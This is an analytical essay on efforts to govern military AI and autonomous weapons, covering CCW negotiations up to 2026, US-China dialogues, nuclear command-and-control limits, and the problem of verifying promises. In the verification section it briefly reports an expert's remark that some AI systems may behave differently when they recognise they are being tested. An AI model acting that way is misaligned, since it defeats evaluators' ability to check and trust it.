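Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. Several of its leaders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions and hoped to repeat that success. Zhu and colleagues doubt that they can, for several reasons:

- Everyone knows what a landmine is, but states cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so a ban has no clear object.
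- Autonomous weapons are more useful than landmines, and states will fight harder to keep them.
- Photographs of people maimed by mines moved the public, while autonomous weapons have not yet caused a comparable, documented disaster.
- A hasty ban would hold back civilian AI and the digital economy.
- Governments can deflect moral pressure by publishing principles, by promising that better technology will obey the law, or by deploying the weapons far from people, for example in the deep sea.

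Supporters of a treaty have good replies to some of these objections. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, rather than a whole technology. Such a rule applies to what a weapon does, so it would not restrict civilian software and would need a less exact definition of autonomy. It would still leave arguments over what counts as adequate.

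States can also ban a weapon before it has claimed many victims. They banned blinding laser weapons in a 1995 CCW protocol, before armies had used them widely. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su accepted this as a victory of morality over power politics, but warned that the ban was narrow and did not prevent other military lasers, such as those that could attack satellites. They thought a protocol on autonomous weapons was possible, but doubted that it would impose strict human control.

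Public opinion is also less indifferent than Zhu and Su suggest when they say that a ban on military AI has too little popular support. In a 2021 Ipsos poll that they cite, covering 28 countries and regions, 61 per cent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21.5 per cent supported them. Opposition was weaker in the United States, at 55 per cent, and in China, at 42 per cent. Campaigners lack a way to turn such opinions into pressure on the governments that matter most.

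Military usefulness is therefore the hardest objection to answer. Campaigners can reply that the landmine treaty changed the behaviour of many armies even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But a treaty without those three would do little about an AI arms race between them.

#### Norms among developers

Zhu and colleagues also see some hope in the people who build AI. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google announced that it would not take on new work once the contract ended. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Zhu and colleagues interpret this partly as an attempt to bridge the gap with private companies.

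They expect developers to split, with some building weapons out of nationalism or for money. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, for example, argued that the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies turned the Pentagon away. The Maven protest shows that employees can make one company withdraw from a programme, but not that they can stop the programme, because a government can hire another contractor.

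Zhu and colleagues conclude that none of the three routes will dominate in the short term and that they will influence one another. This is probably right, but too general to help a government decide where to focus its efforts.

### The 2023 summit in The Hague

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) on 15 and 16 February 2023. Zhu and Su write that more than 2,000 participants from 100 countries attended and that over 60 countries endorsed the summit's "call to action".

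Zhu and Su were most interested in a change of method. Traditional arms control limits equipment, for example by prohibiting a type of missile, but speakers in The Hague preferred to regulate conduct, such as how an army tests a system and who is responsible for its mistakes. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described this as a new and necessary trend. Zhu and Su suggest three reasons for it: nobody can define the equipment clearly, technologically strong states may want to secure their lead before they accept limits on it, and a state that shapes the idea of "responsible AI" gains influence over the rules.

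American officials advertised six guidance documents on responsible AI and a newly updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. One Pentagon official told Defense One that neither China nor Russia had publicly stated what procedures it used to keep military AI safe and reliable. Zhu and Su call this an attempt to stigmatise China. They reply that the United States has more advanced technology and more combat experience, so it naturally regulates sooner.

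That reply explains why China might have had no procedures to publish, but it does not show that the official was wrong. Mako finds that China still reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons, and adds that other major powers are not much more open. This secrecy matters more when rules govern conduct, because inspectors would need an army's records of an attack to find out whether an operator really examined the target.

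Zhu and Su see the summit as part of a wider American strategy to build AI institutions around Western countries and keep China on the margins. But one of their own examples, the Global Partnership on AI, shows that the United States wanted influence over the rules without always being the one pushing for them. Canada and France proposed the partnership, and the United States at first resisted it for fear that overcautious rules would hold back technology. Zhu and Su think it joined later partly to keep its leading role.

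### Where the talks stand at the end of 2026

Diplomacy has since spread across several forums. South Korea hosted a second REAIM summit in September 2024, although, as Blanchard and colleagues note, REAIM has no authority to make law. The UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, has voted on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states in its First Committee supported a resolution urging progress towards a binding instrument. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained, as it had on a 2024 resolution about responsible military AI.

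By the autumn of 2026 a treaty seemed to have momentum. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted for another UN resolution on 29 October. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. But NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post finding that U.S. and Russian negotiators had already weakened the expert group's text by removing several safeguards.

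The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what came next, met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on the 21st after an all-night session. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the mandate was weakened. A clear majority had supported negotiating a legally binding protocol. By two in the morning, the text referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected even to that, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

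*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, confirms that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement. The agreement keeps the subject on the agenda, but the result could be a treaty or only a declaration, and any member can still block either.

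China's position fits neither of the camps in the 2023 study. It supports a binding treaty in principle, though only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. Mako explains that China proposed its own definition in 2022 and had not changed it through the 2025 sessions. A weapon deserves prohibition only if it meets all five of these criteria:

1. It is lethal.
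2. It is fully autonomous, and no human can intervene while it operates.
3. Nobody can terminate it.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves in ways that humans do not control.

Few armies would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover the drone that searches a city for lorries if its operator could call it back, even if it chose its targets badly. For weapons outside the ban, China would require "appropriate" human involvement, which leaves roughly the same freedom as the American phrase "appropriate" human judgment. Zhu and colleagues attribute the missing definition mainly to a lack of knowledge. China's criteria suggest that interests matter at least as much, since Mako observes that they leave many of the systems China is developing outside the ban.

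Løvold concludes that states that want real rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as an earlier coalition did with landmines. They could then write a treaty without a Russian or American veto. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such an agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers. China would probably stay out too, because it considers the CCW the right place for these talks and values having the other major powers there.

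## 2021 to 2026: restraint between China and the United States

China and the United States can also make promises directly to each other, without waiting for the CCW to reach consensus. Zhu ended his December 2021 report with three proposals for them:

1. Both countries should show restraint in developing, deploying and using AI weapons, and should agree on limits soon. Zhu reports that scholars' schemes for regulating military AI generally include two prohibitions: no machines that evolve by themselves and attack people on their own, and no AI in nuclear weapons.
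2. Official talks should cover military AI, if possible through a dedicated dialogue. The two sides could explain their published principles to each other and so reduce the risk of misreading intentions.
3. Scholars should exchange translations of official documents and write a US-China glossary of AI terms, modelled on an earlier glossary of nuclear security terms.

In the joint article of March 2023, Zhu and colleagues add that both governments could agree not to hand nuclear command and control to AI. They warn that worsening relations would make it hard for either side to trust such a promise.

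Most of this has since happened in some form, though not necessarily because of Zhu. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, had already called for military restraint, official talks and an exchange of translated documents in Fu and Allen's *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), a year before Zhu's report. Zhu writes that he drew on the think tank's discussions with American experts. His proposals were therefore largely those of the institution he worked for.

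### The Track 2 dialogue and its glossaries

Those discussions were a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began the talks in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a CISS essay collection.

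Fu helped lead the early rounds with John Allen, the retired general whose essay on hyperwar Zhu cites. The teams discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack, how people should oversee the weapons, and whether states should limit the data used to train them. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated. Both teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Allen stressed that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

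The glossary also came out of this dialogue. By the time Zhu proposed it, experts from both countries had already compared definitions of the main AI terms. He reports that they mostly agreed but differed clearly over some terms. In August 2024 the two teams published separate, parallel glossaries instead of the joint one Zhu had in mind. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* states that the purpose is to understand precisely what each side means. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions could show where the two sides see risks differently.

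Two glossaries may be more useful than one, because an agreed wording can hide a disagreement. The Chinese volume alone, CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) ("Interim Results of Research on AI Terms"), contains two ideas of human control. In its entry on "meaningful human control", a person gives final confirmation at key moments, such as just before a strike. In its entry on trustworthy AI, human control means that people can guide, supervise, interrupt or stop a system. A drone that chooses and attacks targets while an operator watches with a stop button would meet the second definition but not the first. An American negotiator who is promised "human control" should therefore ask which one is meant.

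The same volume has no entry for early warning or nuclear command and control, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The two teams have since published more work on terminology.

Zhu is not among the 14 members of the Chinese working group, but his frequent co-author Chen Qi is, along with two scholars from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, so the group could pass ideas to people close to the armed forces. There is little evidence that governments acted on those ideas. In April 2024, shortly before the first official talks, the teams promised in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* to support both governments. Qi writes that Track 2 dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

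### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, writes that they discussed the risks of the technology and how the world should govern it. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. The joint article had suggested something close to this 20 months earlier, but it referred to the whole system of nuclear command and control, while the leaders' principle was about the weapons.

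The official talks then lapsed. Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, which CISS describes as a resumption. A commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

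This falls short of the dedicated arms dialogue that Zhu wanted. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been the main public voice on the American side. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

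A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning sent to a trade official outside working hours may not reach military commanders in time.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, so it looks like a large step towards Zhu's first proposal. But the promise is vague in three ways:

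- Involvement is weaker than control. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved.
- Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", in the fullest version of his remarks, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. An attack by one drone on one lorry is probably not a major action, so this part could leave most autonomous weapons alone.
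- He spoke of "SI", short for superintelligence. The Trump administration uses this term for advanced AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had accepted it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence". If someone later reads "superintelligence" literally, the promise will not cover the simpler software that armies already use.

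Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The United States had also tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

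Sun's advice, from before the Shenzhen summit, is more cautious than Zhu's. He thinks that on military questions the two countries should build on principles they already share rather than rush into detailed talks. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the rule on nuclear weapons, and later extend it to other strategic systems. Russia may be easier to approach than it was, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements in China that same week on energy and nuclear risks, as Scripps News reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

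### What human control leaves out

The 2024 statement and Zhu's proposals leave open whether AI may warn leaders of an attack or advise them how to respond. The limit Zhu reports in 2021, a ban on AI "in nuclear weapons", could cover early warning, communications and planning. Software that assists people fits more easily with the joint article's wording, that states should not hand nuclear command and control to AI.

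As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI system that watches for missile launches examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as rocket tests, fires and reflections of sunlight. If it mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an attack, it raises one false alarm a year on average. If the chance of a real attack in any year is also one in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack.

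An officer who understands this will look for other evidence, but one who knows only that the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time may believe the alarm and tell the president that missiles are on their way. The president would still make the decision, so the government would have kept its promise of human control.

Some Chinese statements do address advice. Fu wrote in 2020 that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would rule out every decision aid, since no software at the time understood responsibility. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" but did not say how much influence would be excessive.

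Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic" and thinks both countries should also consider the technology's benefits. He suggests dividing nuclear operations into steps and identifying the risks of each.

This is better than arguing about the phrase "human control". The two governments could agree, for example, that AI may flag a possible launch but an independent sensor must confirm it before anyone recommends retaliation. They could also ban software from recommending a nuclear strike. Officers would know from such rules what to do, whereas the 2024 statement covers only who must be in charge.

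Zhu's other limit, on machines that evolve by themselves and attack people, prohibits something few armies want, which is also the weakness of China's official definition of unacceptable weapons.

### Checking a promise about software

A government might keep a promise about nuclear launch decisions without inspections, because it has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. But fear of the other side can weaken those reasons. Zhu quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, as saying in 2016 that the United States would not give machines authority over lethal decisions, but would have to reconsider if rivals such as China and Russia were more willing to do so. Under that policy, a false belief about China could change American practice, so Washington needs a way to find out what China is doing.

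Nuclear arms control offers only limited help. Su and Jia (2025) point out in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the Nuclear Analogy Trap") that a nuclear weapon requires scarce materials such as uranium or plutonium, and large facilities that outsiders can monitor. AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which spread more easily and are harder to control.

Suppose state A, one of the two invented nuclear powers from earlier, lets B's inspectors examine the software in its launch system. They find no AI and record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. If the fingerprint is the same a year later, B knows the program is unchanged. B still does not know whether A's generals rely on another program, on a computer the inspectors never saw, to decide when to launch. A would also be reluctant to allow the inspection, since anyone who studies a nuclear command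 system may learn how to attack it.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, observed in October 2026 that some AI systems may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he thought American and Chinese experts could usefully exchange methods on this subject. At the same event James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not a suitable framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiators would need. He preferred to start with standards, principles and guidelines.

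Su and Jia go further and reject the nuclear comparison as a general guide to governing AI. They argue that regulators know what the danger of nuclear technology is, though they may not know where it is, whereas neither regulators nor developers can predict what the dangers of AI will be. They also consider the Cold War a poor model, because China and the United States depend on each other economically and many other countries and companies matter. Their example of Cold War thinking is the American plan of January 2025 to limit exports of advanced chips and models by dividing the world into blocs. They expect such restrictions to speed up China's efforts to replace American technology.

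Su and Jia cite Zhu's 2023 article when they discuss borrowing from US-Soviet arms control. But that article mainly reports what other scholars proposed, and includes the view that agreement on AI will take as long as agreement on nuclear weapons did. They also quote with approval Chen and Zhu's 2019 CISS report "Uncertainty", which held that uncertainty is normal in international security. The 2019 report is evidently the Chinese original of the unsigned English report *Uncertainties*, so Chen and Zhu very probably wrote the English report too.

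The warning against nuclear analogies is convincing for AI as a whole and for any treaty meant to count or ration algorithms. It is a much weaker objection to Zhu's proposals. A rule about nuclear command applies to a few governments and a few systems, not to a technology that anyone can download, and a glossary doesn't require inspectors.

Communication channels are also still useful despite the criticism. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost 12 hours to receive and decode, as Dong recounts in the CISS collection. The American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline the following June, and first used it formally during the 1967 war in the Middle East. It resolved none of their disputes, but it gave leaders time to check what was happening.

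Qi wants any channel for AI accidents to have a similarly narrow purpose: helping the two sides find out whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, without trying to settle who is to blame. A first message would give the time, the sector affected, the sender's confidence about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the problem. If a fault sent a Chinese drone towards an American ship, such a message could reach Washington before anyone fired.

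The message could also be a lie, so the two sides would still need some trust. But the receiving side could check the message against its own sensor data, which it cannot do with a promise about secret software. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could carry such messages if the two militaries are connected to it.

### What Zhu asks of China

In his first proposal, Zhu says the United States should accept its responsibility as a great power and close gaps in its rules, instead of looking for new ways to use AI in offensive weapons. Besides objecting to AI on nuclear-capable aircraft, he claims, without giving a source, that the US cyber strategy of "persistent engagement", which means confronting opponents continuously in computer networks, has shifted the main use of AI from defence to attack.

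Zhu asks for no change in Chinese policy. The official report that gives China's assurance about its nuclear forces also says that China keeps strengthening the sense of responsibility of the people who handle them. Zhu suggests that the real limit on military AI may be similar caution, taught to the people who use it. Training them is sensible, but a government's praise for its own safety record is not evidence that it restrains its use of AI.

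His proposal for official talks is more even-handed. The two sides would discuss two American documents and three Chinese ones, including a position paper on military AI that China had submitted to the CCW the day before his report came out. American officials could then have asked what China's principles require in practice.

China replies that the United States deserves more criticism because it does more. Jiang argued this on 11 March 2026, when a reporter asked him about American operations against Venezuela and Iran and about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI. He said that such conduct weakens accountability in war and could lead to a loss of control, and he compared the danger to the film *The Terminator*. He added that China opposes using a technological lead to pursue "absolute military dominance".

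The ministry's English and Chinese versions of Jiang's answer differ on the most important point, human control of weapons. In the English version, he says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The Chinese version says only that people should take the leading role in military uses of AI and does not mention weapon systems. China had already accepted human control of weapons in its 2021 position paper, so the difference probably does not reflect a change of policy. It shows why Zhu was right to want experts to compare translations.

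China can also argue that its promise never to use nuclear weapons first reduces its need for fast, automated decisions, because it intends to fire only after an attack. Qi recommends that both countries make this promise to protect stability. Because China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, detailed disclosures could harm it more if they helped an enemy find its launchers.

These are good reasons to keep locations and technical details secret, but they do not explain why China could not say whether it uses AI in nuclear early warning, or what a person must check before acting on the AI's advice. Zhu can name the B-2 because Americans discuss it in public, and a critic who relies on public sources will find more to say about the more open country.

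Geopolitechs reports in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* that both countries stayed out of a declaration on responsible military AI, so the United States is not consistently more willing than China to accept rules either. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, wrote in November 2025 that the two countries share a special responsibility for governing military AI. A Chinese researcher who wanted to apply that principle equally to both countries could start by asking Beijing the same question Zhu asked about the B-2.
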